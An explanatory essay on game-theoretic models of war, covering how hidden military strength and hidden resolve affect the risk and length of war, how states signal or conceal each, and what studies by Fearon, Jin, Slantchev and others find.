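| What the government doesn't know | Offers | Average war | Longest war | Chance of war | Ends in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels' costs only | Monthly | 1.9 months | 3 months | 58% | 84% |
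| Costs, and whether rebels win 51% or 49% of decisive wars | Monthly | 4.4 months | 9 months | 78% | 65% |
| Costs, and whether rebels win 75% or 25% of decisive wars | Monthly | 1 year | 5.2 years | 26% | 3% |
| Costs, and whether it can crush the rebels, which takes a year if they are weak | Monthly | 1.2 years | 2.9 years | 77% | 73% |
| The same | Weekly | 1 year | 2.7 years | 85% | 79% |
| Only whether it can crush the rebels, which takes three years if they are weak | Monthly | 3.4 years | 8.7 years | 87% | 69% |

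When the difference in strength is large and battle reveals nothing, as in the third row, war breaks out only about a quarter of the time. Weak rebels nearly always take the first offer, and the strong ones who refuse it fight until one side wins. When survival does reveal strength, weak rebels refuse the first offers more often, so war is more likely to begin, but it is also much more likely to end in a deal. Fearon and Jin are not certain why, but they suggest that the government gains bargaining power because fighting helps sort weak rebels from strong ones.

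In all these cases a settlement is most likely near the start of the war or at the end. In between, the government keeps raising its offer and the rebels keep refusing.

### When nobody can enforce a deal

In the model so far, the government has had to honour any offer the rebels accept, even one it regrets. Unlike a car buyer who has signed a contract, a government can go back to war. Fearon and Jin therefore let the government decide, after the rebels accept, whether to carry out the deal or continue fighting.

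Suppose that weak rebels accept an offer a strong group would have refused. The government now knows they are weak and can cut its terms to the least they would accept, which is worth no more to them than war. If they refuse and keep fighting, they get the value of war plus some chance of surviving until the government offers the strong group's terms. They therefore refuse every low offer, and the government knows they will. It may keep making such offers, but none can produce a settlement. Fearon (2007) called this a ratchet effect in an earlier draft of *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, because each concession becomes the starting point for the next demand.

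The government can then learn how strong the rebels are only from the fighting. In the insurgency where weak rebels last a year on average, it begins 75 percent sure that the rebels are weak. If they keep fighting, that estimate falls to 52 percent after one year, 29 percent after two, 13 percent after three, 5 percent after four and 2 percent after five.

The government gives up when its chance of victory in the coming year falls to roughly 2 percent. Peace with strong rebels would leave it 0.5 a year and fighting leaves it 0.3, so it loses 0.2 for each year of war. Victory would bring it an extra 0.5 a year for ever, which is worth 10 at a discount rate of 5 percent, so a 2 percent chance of victory makes up for the year's loss. A war against strong rebels lasts five years without a serious offer and then ends suddenly in a settlement. If the government had to honour accepted offers, the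 war would last 2.7 years at most.

The war's length also depends on the terms rebels can expect after admitting weakness. If they could expect the best terms available to a weak group instead of the worst, the government would make serious offers for a short time at the start of the war. After that it would again make no serious offers, and the fighting would last up to 2.7 years.

Fearon and Jin also consider a mediator who can bind both sides in advance. The best procedure offers rebels a choice between a modest settlement now and the strong group's terms after a fixed period of fighting, which is about 1.6 years in the insurgency example. A shorter period would tempt weak rebels to claim the better terms, unless the mediator raised their immediate settlement above what the government was willing to offer. This is a wartime version of Fey and Ramsay's result that no procedure can guarantee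 peace when the costs of war are low enough. Fearon and Jin regard the procedure as unrealistic because it requires both sides to keep fighting on a schedule, and to fight to the finish if either rejects the plan.

Hidden costs of fighting do not lead to long wars, even when nobody enforces agreements. Oliver Hart and Jean Tirole found in 1988 that a seller who rents out a good and cannot promise to keep the price steady offers the low price from the start, since customers won't reveal that they would pay more and the seller has no other way to find out. A government facing rebels with hidden costs is in the same position, because watching them survive a battle doesn't show how much they mind the losses. When the rebels' strength is hidden, the government can learn about it by fighting them, and in the model it does so.

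### What the numbers depend on

Fearon and Jin say their model is too simple to calibrate to real wars. They chose the parameters that determine how long its wars last, and some of these choices change the results a good deal. In one case where battle reveals nothing, lowering the discount rate from 5 to 1 percent lengthens the longest war from 5.8 years to 7.7. In the insurgency case, lowering the government's initial confidence that the rebels are weak from 75 to 50 percent shortens the longest war slightly, from 2.9 years to 2.6, but lengthens the average war from 1.2 years to 1.75, because more of the rebel groups are strong and hold out to the end.

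The model also has only two types, and only the rebels, who never make offers, hide anything. Fearon and Jin expect that if the rebels made the offers, hidden strength could still cause delay, as Gerardi, Hörner and Maestri found for buyers and sellers in 2014, but hidden costs would not. They did not analyse wars in which a strong group should win quickly, so that a long war is a sign of weakness. They suspect that in such wars the government might stop making serious offers even if it had to keep its promises.

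Powell's model allows more than two types, but his conclusion about hidden strength is more limited. As Fearon and Jin describe it, the two sides may have to fight at least one battle before they settle, and they learn from both the offers and the battle. He did not examine how much fighting this could produce when offers come quickly. Like most theorists of wartime bargaining, he also assumed that states carry out their agreements.

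### Long wars without serious talks

The version without enforcement produces a pattern that historians have often described, in which two sides fight for incompatible aims, barely change them for months or years, and then settle within a short time. Dan Reiter's *How Wars End* (2009) examined 22 decisions about ending six major wars between states and found that leaders often kept their demands unchanged, or even increased them, after serious defeats. Two of the three main reasons were fear that the enemy would break an agreement and fear that a concession would look like weakness.

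In *Words of War*, the political scientist Eric Min provides more systematic evidence, using daily records he collected of battles and negotiations in two centuries of wars between states. About two-thirds of these wars ended in a negotiated agreement. Min finds that governments left to themselves are reluctant to propose talks, because the proposal may signal weakness and encourage the enemy to fight harder. They mostly negotiate after the fighting has made clear which side is ahead, and such talks are more likely to be sincere. This supports the idea that governments learn about strength from battle and have trouble learning about it in negotiations.

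Min also finds that clear trends on the battlefield predict negotiations much better than stalemate does. This fits less well with Fearon and Jin's model of insurgency, in which stalemate persuades the government to settle. Min's data cover wars between states, so they do not rule this out for civil wars, but they suggest that the model is a poor guide to wars between two regular armies.

The model also leaves out the military uses of negotiations. In Fearon and Jin's game, making an offer takes no time, and a rejected offer changes nothing on the battlefield. Min argues that governments use negotiations to rest and resupply their forces. In October 2022, Ukraine refused a Russian call for talks and a ceasefire because it feared that Russia would use the pause to conscript soldiers and prepare an offensive, and Russian sources later confirmed that this was the plan. Since 1945, outside pressure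 has made it harder for governments to refuse talks. In *Talking While Fighting* (2020), Min finds that negotiations have become more frequent since then and much less likely to signal the end of a war. A government can therefore negotiate for years without making a serious offer.

Hidden strength is only one explanation for fighting without bargaining. A state may refuse to stop because it expects its enemy to grow stronger and then break the agreement. Fearon and Jin point out that this would lead to fights to the finish, while many wars end in settlements. But they accept that the difficulty of guaranteeing a power-sharing deal probably better explains why many civil wars last so long. Leaders on both sides may also be overconfident until the fighting corrects them. In that case their demands should shift steadily as news comes in, but Reiter's cases suggest that demands often stay fixed.

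Outsiders who want to end a war need to know which explanation applies. If both sides are overconfident, a third party can help by giving them a better military assessment. If weak rebels refuse to settle because the government would then demand more, they need a third party that can hold the government to its offer.

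## When is hidden resolve the greater danger, and can the two be separated?

Fey and Ramsay call uncertainty about a rival's costs "relatively benign", and the long wars in Fearon and Jin's model also come from hidden strength. Both results assume ample opportunity to bargain. Fey and Ramsay ask whether any procedure could keep the peace, including procedures that no government would choose, and Fearon and Jin let a government improve its offer every day. In crises where one side states its terms once and attacks if the other refuses, hidden resolve can create the greater risk of war.

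### One offer under each kind of secret

This version of the 100-dollar game has new costs. War costs A 5 dollars and B 10 on average, so the total cost C is 15. The odds are even on average, so war is worth 40 dollars to an average B. A makes one offer, and B accepts it or fights.

Suppose B's strength is hidden. A knows that war would cost B 10 dollars, but B's chance of winning may be anywhere between 40 and 60 percent. Now suppose instead that B's resolve is hidden. A knows that B's chance of winning is 50 percent, but B's cost may be anywhere between 0 and 20 dollars. In both cases, A thinks every value in the range is equally likely, and war is worth between 30 and 50 dollars to B, so the spread d is 20. B accepts any offer at least equal to its own value for war. B therefore behaves the same way in both cases, but A behaves differently.

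If A raises its offer by a dollar, it wastes that dollar on every type of B that would have accepted anyway. In return it wins over the types whose value for war falls within that extra dollar, which are a share 1/d of the total. A should keep raising the offer until the two effects balance:

chance that B accepts = (what A saves by not fighting the type it has just won over) / d.

With hidden strength, the saving is always C. The type just won over is indifferent between the offer and war, so A keeps everything that war would have destroyed, which is 15 dollars. B accepts with probability C/d, and

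chance of war = 1 − C/d = 1 − 15/20 = 25 percent.

A offers 45 dollars, and only a B that values war at more than 45 fights.

With hidden costs, the saving shrinks as the offer rises. A type that holds out for a better offer does so because war costs it little, and a war that costs B little also destroys little. When the offer is x, the type just won over has a cost of 50 − x, so A saves 5 + 50 − x. The chance that B accepts is (x − 30)/d. Setting d times that chance equal to the saving gives x = 42.5, and in general

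chance of war = 3/4 − C/(2d) = 0.75 − 15/40 = 37.5 percent.

Hidden resolve therefore leads to war 50 percent more often than hidden strength, even though B's value for war varies by the same amount in both cases. This is because A does worse in a war against a strong B than against a merely resolute one, so it offers more to avoid fighting the strong one. In either case, A could avoid all risk of war by offering 50 dollars and keeping 50. Offering less and risking war raises A's average payoff to 52.8 dollars when resolve is hidden, but only to 50.6 dollars when strength is hidden.

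A starts taking risks over hidden costs once the spread d exceeds two-thirds of C, or 10 dollars here, but takes none over hidden strength until d exceeds C, or 15 dollars. When d is between 10 and 15 dollars, A therefore takes a risk only if the uncertainty is about costs.

### Costs cannot fall below zero

Both formulas give 50 percent when d is twice the total cost of war, C. When d is larger, hidden strength is riskier. The spread of hidden costs can't be that large, because a cost can't be less than zero. If B's cost averages 10 dollars, for example, the range can't be wider than 0 to 20. In general, the spread of B's costs is at most twice their average, which is less than twice C.

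Uncertainty about strength has no such limit. Suppose A knows only that B's chance of winning lies between 30 and 70 percent. The spread doubles to 40 dollars, and the chance of war rises to 1 − 15/40 = 62.5 percent. A's best offer drops to 35 dollars, which even a B of average strength refuses. The wider spread also raises Fey and Ramsay's cost threshold from 10 dollars to 20. With a total cost of 15 dollars, a fixed split could have kept the peace at the narrower spread, but no procedure can guarantee peace at the wider one.

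Costs can span a 40-dollar range only if their average rises too. If B's cost lies anywhere between 0 and 40 dollars, its average is 20, C becomes 25, and the chance of war is about 44 percent. Whenever the lowest possible cost is zero, the formula reduces to Fearon's, (1 − cA/m)/2, where m is the highest possible cost. The chance of war then stays below 50 percent however large m gets.

The ceiling depends on A thinking all costs in the range are equally likely. In the earlier game, where B's cost was either 10 or 30 dollars, suppose A's own cost is 5 and A thinks there is a 45 percent chance that B is irresolute. Demanding 80 dollars then earns A 60.75 on average, slightly more than the 60 it could get without risking war. A therefore demands 80, and war follows 55 percent of the time. When A's beliefs about resolve are not spread evenly over the range, hidden resolve can be as dangerous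 as wide uncertainty about strength.

Whether hidden resolve is the greater danger depends on how uncertain states are about resolve compared with strength. Two rivals who have studied each other's armies for decades may know the odds of victory to within a few percentage points and still misjudge how much the other cares about an island. For states that are closely matched, or that have not fought recently, there may be more uncertainty about strength. In *Information, Power, and War* (2003), Reed combined the one-offer model with data on disputes and found that the gaps in what states know about each other are largest when their power is nearly equal, which makes armed conflict more likely.

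The calculation also assumes that war is one gamble that ends the dispute. Debs (2024) argues in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance* that resolve affects what a state receives only while it is fighting, whereas strength also affects what it can demand afterwards. Hidden strength therefore matters more if a battle can end in stalemate and bargaining resumes.

### Less uncertainty, more war

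*Learning to Fight* (Fey 2015) shows that a single piece of news can narrow A's uncertainty about B's strength without lowering the risk of war. It starts from the case where A knows nothing, so any chance of winning between 0 and 100 percent is equally likely. In the formula, d is then 100, and with a total cost of 15 dollars the chance of war is 85 percent. A then sees the result of a skirmish, an exercise or somebody else's war. The news is good with a probability equal to A's true chance of winning, so it is informative but unreliable.

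Suppose the news from the skirmish is bad. A now thinks it is probably the weaker side, and it is less uncertain than before, with the variance of its beliefs down from 1/12 to 1/18. A lowers its demand from 95 dollars to 80, but the chance of war still rises from 85 to 91 percent. B is now probably strong, and a demand low enough to satisfy most of the strong types would give away more than A is willing to lose. After good news, the chance of war falls to 74 percent. Good and bad news are equally likely in advance, so the skirmish slightly lowers the chance of war on average but raises it half the time.

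Fey finds that bad news has this effect whenever the total cost of war is below a quarter of the prize, and that good news can have it when the cost is above three-quarters. In some cases, a long series of informative signals almost certainly leaves the risk of war higher than it was with no signals, though the risk goes to zero in the very long run, as A approaches certainty. The formula 1 − C/d therefore applies to comparisons between wide and narrow ranges of equally likely values. It doesn't show that every improvement in intelligence about a rival's army makes a particular crisis safer.

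### Paying to learn one's own strength

In these examples B always knows its own strength and costs, but governments often have to find out theirs. Gibilisco and colleagues note that Russia held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be, and that American administrations privately tried to estimate the domestic costs of war before fighting Iraq in 1991 and 2003. A government deciding how thoroughly to test an AI-enabled weapon makes a similar choice. In their model, B decides whether to secretly spend resources to learn its strength or its costs before it hears A's single offer.

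In the hidden-strength example with a spread of 20 dollars, a B that hasn't checked its army's strength values war at 40, so an A that expected this would offer 40. But checking is worth most to B at that offer. Half the time B would find that its army is better than average and war beats the offer, by 5 dollars on average, so checking is worth 2.50. If A expects B to have checked, it offers 45. B then has only a one-in-four chance of finding war better, by 2.50 on average, so checking is worth about 62 cents.

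If checking costs more than 2.50, B never checks, A offers 40, and there is no war. If it costs less than 0.62, B always checks, and war follows 25 percent of the time, as before. Suppose it costs 1.60. B wouldn't check if A expected it to and offered 45, but would if A expected it not to and offered 40. In the only equilibrium, A can't be sure whether B will check. A offers 42, which makes checking worth exactly what it costs, and B checks 87 percent of the time.

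Gibilisco and colleagues' formulas give these results for the example:

| Price of checking | How often B checks | A's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below $0.62 | Always | $45.00 | 25% |
| $1.00 | 94% | $43.70 | 30% |
| $1.60 | 87% | $42.00 | 35% |
| Just under $2.50 | 80% | $40.00 | 40% |
| Above $2.50 | Never | $40.00 | 0% |

War is most likely when learning is moderately costly, even though B then has private information less often than when learning costs little. As the cost rises from low to moderate, B learns less often, which by itself would reduce the risk of war, but A also becomes less generous, which increases the risk by more.

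When costs are hidden, the risk rises to the same 40 percent, but from 37.5 percent. B is also more inclined to check its costs than its strength. At a price of 1 dollar, it always checks its costs but checks its strength 94 percent of the time. B gains less from checking its strength because A is more anxious to avoid fighting a B that has discovered it is strong, and so raises its offer more when it suspects B has checked.

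When the spread is more than twice the total cost of war, learning prevents some wars. With strength spread over 40 dollars, A offers 35 to a B it believes has checked its own strength. A B that has checked finds three times in eight that its army is too weak to do better than 35 by fighting, and accepts. One that hasn't checked still values war at 40 and refuses, so A can cause a war by mistake if it wrongly believes B has checked.

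More uncertainty about costs can lead to more peace, because a wider range can give B more reason to check, and a B that checks sometimes finds that it should accept a stingy offer. When the uncertainty concerns strength, A's stingy offer falls so fast as the range widens that checking becomes less worthwhile. Gibilisco and colleagues therefore find that more uncertainty about relative strength either raises the risk of war or leaves it unchanged.

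The exception for costs is narrow. It applies only when the spread is more than twice C, which requires some types of B to gain more from the fighting itself than A loses. These types have negative costs, and no deal could satisfy both them and A. In one of the paper's illustrations, war costs A 5 dollars and B 10 on average, and learning costs 5. The risk of war drops from about 71 to 67 percent when the spread reaches 90, which puts B's cost anywhere between −35 and 55 dollars. A leader who expects a war to rescue his government might fit the lower end.

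The result about strength has some historical support. Gibilisco and colleagues cite Tchaouchev's 2025 study of fifteenth-century gunpowder artillery, which found that early uncertainty about what cannons could do fuelled conflict, and that battlefield demonstrations later reduced it by bringing states' beliefs together.

The results depend on B deciding, before it hears A's offer, whether to check its chances. If A made its offer first, as it might at a scheduled summit, it could sometimes offer enough that B would accept without checking. B might also gain from letting A know that it has held exercises while keeping the results secret, a possibility the paper leaves for later work.

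### Nerves and capabilities

States in a nuclear crisis mostly take steps short of war, each of which carries some risk of a war that neither side wants. In the usual account, both sides let the danger grow until the less resolute one backs down. Kenkel and Schram (2024), in *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, ask whether the more resolute state runs the larger risks.

In their example of a contest of nerves, a defender can answer a challenge mildly or boldly. The mild answer saves 40 percent of what is in dispute, with a 5 percent risk of escalation to war, and the bold answer saves 75 percent, with a 20 percent risk. War is worth −1 to a resolute defender and −2 to an irresolute one. The resolute defender therefore averages 0.8 × 0.75 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.40 from the bold answer and 0.33 from the mild one, while the irresolute defender averages 0.20 and 0.28. Each chooses the answer with the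 higher average, so the resolute defender runs a greater risk of war but does better on average. Kenkel and Schram use Fey and Ramsay's method to prove that this pattern holds under any bargaining procedure, as long as each action lowers every type's payoff by the same amount.

In what they call a contest of capabilities, the actions themselves are expensive, and some types of state can carry them out more cheaply than others. Their cases include the Berlin Airlift and Western arms for Ukraine. They argue that Western governments sent weapons because the weapons changed what happened on the battlefield, not in the hope that Russia would lose its nerve first, and that these governments accepted some risk of a wider war in doing so.

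Suppose the two answers save as much and risk as much as before, but war is worth −0.1 to the resolute defender and −0.3 to the irresolute one. The mild answer lowers the resolute defender's payoff by 0.10 and the bold one lowers it by 0.40. For the irresolute defender, the reductions are 0.45 and 0.50. The resolute defender prefers the mild answer, which yields 0.275 rather than 0.18. The irresolute defender prefers the bold answer, which yields 0.04 rather than −0.085, because it saves more and lowers the payoff by only 0.05 more than the mild one. The irresolute defender therefore runs a 20 percent risk of war, compared with 5 percent for the resolute one.

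Which pattern appears depends on two quantities. The first is how much more the step from mild to bold costs the resolute state than the irresolute one, which in this example is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The second is the extra risk from that step multiplied by the difference in what war is worth to the two types, which is 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03. When the first quantity is larger, as it is here, more resolute states behave more cautiously, and when it is smaller, the usual pattern returns. The theorem shows only whether risk rises or falls with resolve. How steeply it does so depends on how the two sides bargain.

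A rival that sees a state respond cautiously can't safely conclude that it lacks resolve, because the state may have an easy way to hold its position. A state that seems reckless may be one that is bad at more limited responses. Kenkel and Schram suggest North Korea as a state that may be willing to raise nuclear risk but is much less able to fight a conventional war, launch limited airstrikes or impose sanctions.

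In their main model, resolve is how much war is worth to the defender, which depends on its capabilities as well as its motives. The results hold whether greater resolve leaves the challenger's prospects in war unchanged, as with hidden costs, or worsens them, as with hidden strength. In another version, resolve is how much the defender values the prize. In a contest of nerves, the risk of accidental war still rises with resolve, provided nobody starts a war on purpose. If some types do, the total chance of war can rise and then fall as the defender values the prize more.

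### Where strength and resolve overlap

Kenkel and Schram's broad definition reflects a difficulty with Fearon's formula, which treats a state's chance of winning and its cost of war as separate when in practice each depends on the other. France in Algeria and the United States in Vietnam had the stronger armies but gave up first. A state that will accept heavy losses for years can outlast one that won't, so its resolve is part of its chance of winning, and a rival that misjudges its resolve also misjudges how the war will go. Military strength also lowers the cost of war. An army with good air defences loses fewer people and less equipment, which makes its government readier to fight.

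A single secret can also affect a state's payoffs from both war and limited action. In their earlier paper on sanctions, cyberattacks and limited strikes, Kenkel and Schram consider a state that knows of undisclosed flaws in its rival's networks. The flaws would help it in a full war and make a small, precise attack more effective. Other secrets raise one payoff and lower the other. A leader privately worried about losing support at home may welcome a war that rallies the public, but see little use in tariffs or minor attacks that rally nobody. In one of the paper's examples, one defender gets 0.2 from war and 0.5 from limited action, while another gets 0.4 from war and 0.3 from limited action. The second defender fights and gets 0.4, so it is worse off than the first even though its payoff from war is higher. The standard models rule this out.

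The scale that Gibilisco and colleagues use makes it possible to work out what such overlap does to the risk of war. If a share λ of B's hidden advantage raises its chance of winning and the rest lowers its cost, then after one offer to a B that knows its own type

chance of war = 1/2 + (1/2 − C/d) / (2 − λ),

which gives the formula for hidden strength when λ is 1 and the formula for hidden costs when λ is 0. In the example with C = 15 and d = 20, an even mixture gives 33 percent, between the 25 and 37.5 percent of the pure cases.

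An even mixture with the same spread is rarely realistic, though. If A is unsure about both B's chance of winning and B's cost, the two uncertainties add up or cancel out, depending on how they are related. Suppose, as before, that B's chance of winning lies between 40 and 60 percent and its cost between 0 and 20 dollars, but that both are now hidden.

| What A doesn't know about B | What war may be worth to B | Chance of war |
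|---|---|---|
| Its chance of winning | $30 to $50 | 25% |
| Its cost | $30 to $50 | 37.5% |
| Both, unrelated to each other | $20 to $60 | 39% |
| Both, and the stronger B is, the lower its cost | $20 to $60 | 58% |
| Both, and the stronger B is, the higher its cost | $40 | 0% |

If better armies also lower the cost of war, the two differences add up, the spread doubles to 40 dollars, and war becomes more likely than not. If the stronger types have less at stake, the differences cancel. A wealthy power with excellent weapons and a public that cares little about the dispute may get the same from war as a poor and determined one. In the table's last row, every type of B values war at exactly 40 dollars, so A can offer 40, which every type accepts, without knowing which type it faces.

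An intelligence service that estimates a rival's forces and intentions separately can therefore get both ranges right and still misjudge the danger, because the danger depends on whether a stronger rival is also more willing to fight. A refusal also doesn't show how much of B's resistance comes from strength and how much from resolve. If B's strength and costs are independent and A is equally uncertain about each, then when B turns out to value war at 50 dollars instead of 40, on average half of the difference comes from a better army and half from lower costs. A should then raise its estimate of B's chance of winning by five percentage points. A will be too optimistic about the war if it attributes the refusal entirely to resolve, and will concede more than it needs to if it attributes the refusal entirely to strength.

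## Why is strength harder to signal than resolve?

When a state refuses an offer, its rival learns that the state expects to do well from war, but not why. A state that wants better terms therefore has reason to give clearer evidence of its strength or resolve. Fearon lists five common ways: building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliance treaties, supporting troops in a foreign country, and making announcements that would be politically damaging at home to go back on. Unlike cheap talk, these are costly signals. A state may spend money it can't recover (sinking costs), make backing down more painful for itself (tying its hands), or accept a higher risk of war.

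### Spending, promising and taking risks

Suppose A and B have even odds of winning a war that would do 25 dollars' worth of damage to A and cost B 15 percent of what the prize is worth to B. B knows all this but doesn't know whether A values the prize at 100 dollars or 500. An irresolute A, which values it at 100 dollars, would accept 25 percent of the prize rather than fight, while a resolute A, which values it at 500, would want at least 45 percent. B would concede up to 65 percent to either. Suppose the two sides settle halfway between the least B thinks A would accept and the most B would concede. A then gets 45 percent if B thinks it is irresolute and 55 percent if B thinks it is resolute.

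Now A can move troops to the border for 20 dollars, which it won't get back. Convincing B that it is resolute gets A an extra 10 percent of the prize, which is worth 50 dollars to a resolute A and 10 dollars to an irresolute one. The resolute A gains 30 dollars by sending troops, and the irresolute one would lose 10. So if A sends troops, B can conclude that it is resolute. Any cost between 10 and 50 dollars would have the same effect. The online lesson *Costly Signaling* on Game Theory 101 likewise explains that less resolved states won't pay for the signal because they care less about the issue.

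Signals can help even when some irresolute states copy them. In his lecture notes *National Security Strategy* (2014), Slantchev models a crisis in which a challenger can escalate and the defender then gives way or resists. Winning is worth 10 to the challenger, backing down is worth −10, and the status quo is worth 0. If the defender resists, a tough challenger fights and a weak one backs down. When escalating is free, weak challengers sometimes bluff, and the defender resists half the time. If escalating reduces a weak challenger's payoff by 11, weak challengers never bluff, because even victory would leave them worse off than the status quo. If it reduces the payoff by 7, victory is still worth 3, so they bluff as often as before, but the defender needs to resist only 15 percent of the time to make bluffing no better than the status quo. If 40 percent of challengers are tough, the chance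 of war is then 6 percent, compared with 20 percent when escalating is free.

A public promise can change how resolved a state is. In Slantchev's crisis, the weak challenger values a war with a weak defender at −12, so it would rather back down, which is worth −10. If its leader has publicly promised to stand firm and would lose a further 6 by breaking the promise, backing down is worth −16, so the challenger will fight, although it was bluffing before the promise.

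A state can also take a step that might start a war by accident, such as putting its nuclear forces on alert. In the example with the troops, suppose an alert by A leads to war with probability r and otherwise convinces B that A is resolute. War is worth 25 dollars to an irresolute A, so the alert gives it 55 − 30r dollars on average, compared with 45 if it does nothing. It won't go on alert if r is above one-third. A resolute A values war at 45 dollars, the same amount it gets by doing nothing, so it gains from the alert at any risk short of certain war.

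In some negotiations, a state can convey resolve without any of these costs. Trager's *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (2013) shows that a larger demand makes a state look more resolved if both sides share the gains from avoiding war and if even a credible high demand may fail. This signal doesn't depend on risking war and often makes war less likely. Fearon's result that statements reveal nothing came from a model in which one side set the terms.

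However, signals of resolve don't always persuade their audience. *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three controlled experiments that randomly gave some participants high resolve. These participants were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but those who saw the signals didn't give way as the senders expected.

### The same actions as evidence of strength

Sending troops convinced B because a resolute A valued the prize more. Suppose instead that A always values the prize at 100 dollars, and B doesn't know whether a war would do 25 dollars of damage to A or 5. The least A will accept is again 25 or 45 percent, and the settlements are again 45 and 55 percent. But now the extra 10 percent is worth 10 dollars to both types. Both will send troops if it costs less than that, and neither will if it costs more.

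The same is true when B knows the damage is 25 dollars but doesn't know whether A's chance of winning is 50 or 70 percent. B expects to do worse against a strong A, so it would concede up to 85 percent instead of 65, and the settlement rises from 45 percent to 65. Convincing B that A is strong is therefore worth 20 dollars to A, whether A is strong or weak.

| What B doesn't know about A | A's share before and after convincing B | What the extra share is worth to A | Spending that convinces B | Risk of war that convinces B |
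|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the prize ($100 or $500) | 45%, then 55% | $10 or $50 | $10 to $50 | Above 33% |
| Damage from war ($25 or $5) | 45%, then 55% | $10 for both types | None | Above 33% |
| Chance of winning (50% or 70%) | 45%, then 65% | $20 for both types | None | Above 50% |

The textbook chapter *Military Mobilizations and Costly Signals* also explains that mobilising can reveal how much a state cares about the issue, but is less useful for revealing its costs of war or the quality of its army. Fey and Ramsay's equivalence between an unknown value for the issue and an unknown cost of war therefore no longer holds once a state can spend money before it chooses between a settlement and war.

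Taking risks can still show strength, because war is worse for a weak state than for a strong one. But a weak A has more to gain from looking strong than an irresolute A has from looking resolute, so it takes a greater risk to deter it from bluffing. In the example, the risk has to be above 50 percent to deter a weak A, compared with 33 percent for an irresolute A.

Another problem arises when B is unsure about both A's strength and its resolve. Suppose the prize is 100 dollars, and compare an A with a 50 percent chance of winning that would suffer 5 dollars' worth of damage with an A that has a 70 percent chance and would suffer 25. War is worth 45 dollars to each, so both would make the same choice when offered any gamble between a settlement and war, and B can't tell them apart by the risks they take. But war is worth 20 dollars less to B against the stronger one. Public promises don't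 solve this problem either, because B may fully believe that A's leader can't back down and still choose to fight, thinking its own army will win.

A strong state therefore needs to do something that its strength makes easier. One possibility, from *Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022), is to fight at a deliberate disadvantage. Suppose A announces that it would hold back part of its forces in a war, which would lower a strong army's chance of winning from 70 percent to 65 but a weak army's from 50 percent to 20. If A still gets 65 dollars when it convinces B, a risk of war of about 29 percent is now enough to stop a weak A from imitating a strong one. The handicap is convincing only if there is some risk of war, since a state that was certain not to fight could promise to hold back forces without losing anything.

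### Pretending to be weak

A state can prove its strength more directly by showing its army, weapon or plan, but the enemy can then prepare for it. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* (2010) studies this problem through China's intervention in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, the United States had to decide whether to send its forces into North Korea and unify the country. American officials concluded that China was unlikely to intervene, partly because they saw no serious preparations. China had not sent large forces south of the Yalu River, mobilised its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids. In late November the American command estimated that at most 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" were in Korea, but China had moved in more than 300,000 troops over mountain roads. The troops hid during the day, and any unit that had to march in daylight had orders to stand still if aircraft appeared.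 They shattered the offensive that General Douglas MacArthur began on 24 November.

The strategist Thomas Schelling thought China might have persuaded the Americans to stop their advance in Korea by entering the war early and conspicuously. But Chinese troops had little protection against American air power, and if exposed, they might have been destroyed before they could fight. Slantchev argues that by hiding its army, China gave up some chance of deterring the Americans so that it would do better if deterrence failed.

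In his model, A knows whether its army is weak or strong and makes a demand. B either accepts or goes to war, and it can mobilise more forces before fighting. Suppose the prize is worth 100 dollars, war costs A 5 dollars and B 10, and mobilising costs B another 10. A's chances of winning are as follows.

| | B doesn't mobilise | B mobilises |
|---|---|---|
| A is weak | 20% | 15% |
| A is strong | 80% | 55% |

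B expects to gain from mobilising only if it thinks there is more than a 25 percent chance that A is strong. If A is strong, it therefore wants B to think so when B decides whether to accept the demand, but to think A is weak if they go to war.

In one equilibrium of this example, a weak A always demands 45 dollars. A strong A sometimes demands 75, which shows that it is strong, and sometimes demands 45. B refuses the demand for 75 four times in five and mobilises when it does. It refuses the demand for 45 one time in three and doesn't mobilise. The strong A's average payoffs from the two demands are

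demanding 75: 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × (55 − 5) = 55 dollars,

demanding 45: (2/3) × 45 + (1/3) × (80 − 5) = 55 dollars.

By making the smaller demand, a strong A gets worse terms if B accepts but fares much better in a war if B refuses. If B initially thinks there is a 40 percent chance that A is strong, a strong A pretends to be weak half the time by demanding 45. After seeing that demand, B thinks there is a 25 percent chance that A is strong, so it has no reason to mobilise.

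Slantchev finds that a strong A pretends to be weak less often when mobilising helps B more. If mobilising lowered a strong A's chance of winning to 50 percent instead of 55, A would pretend only 37.5 percent of the time. Surprise would be worth more to A, but B would mobilise at a lower level of suspicion, so A would find it harder to keep B off guard. When surprise is worth little enough, B can accept the smaller demand every time, and pretending to be weak carries no risk of war.

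In another version, each side chooses how much effort to put into the war. The more convinced B is that A is strong, the harder B fights and the worse a strong A does. A strong A's incentive to hide its strength therefore doesn't depend on the particular assumptions about mobilising.

Under the model, a state has a reason to keep a defensive alliance secret, even though the alliance can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. Announcing it would prompt the enemy to arm or find allies of its own. The model also implies that a state can't safely assume a rival is weak just because the rival hasn't made a show of force. Pretending to be weak can also lead a state to misread its opponent. Suppose state A has pretended to be weak and state B then takes bold risks. A would normally see those risks as a sign that B is strong, but because A knows it has misled B, it may attribute them to the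 deception, even when B has good reasons for confidence.

Slantchev doubts that democracies have an advantage in crises just because their public debates make their resolve easier to judge. A believable threat can also prompt an opponent to prepare. He acknowledges that his account of 1950 leaves out domestic politics in both countries, and that war may already have been unavoidable by November.

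States sometimes hide resolve, as they hide strength, to keep a rival from preparing for war. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes a highly resolved state that believes its rival is also resolved but underestimates the state's resolve. Showing that resolve would probably lead the rival to prepare for war, so the state says nothing, even though the rival would sometimes have given way to avoid a war. States have more reason to hide strength, because what they would show is often what the enemy needs to know to defend itself.

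### Keeping the other side guessing

In Slantchev's model, A's strength is already a secret when the crisis begins. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, ask where such secrets come from. In their models, states start with no private information and decide how much to invest in their armies before they bargain. They find that, across a large class of these models, states have an incentive to keep each other uncertain about how much they have invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

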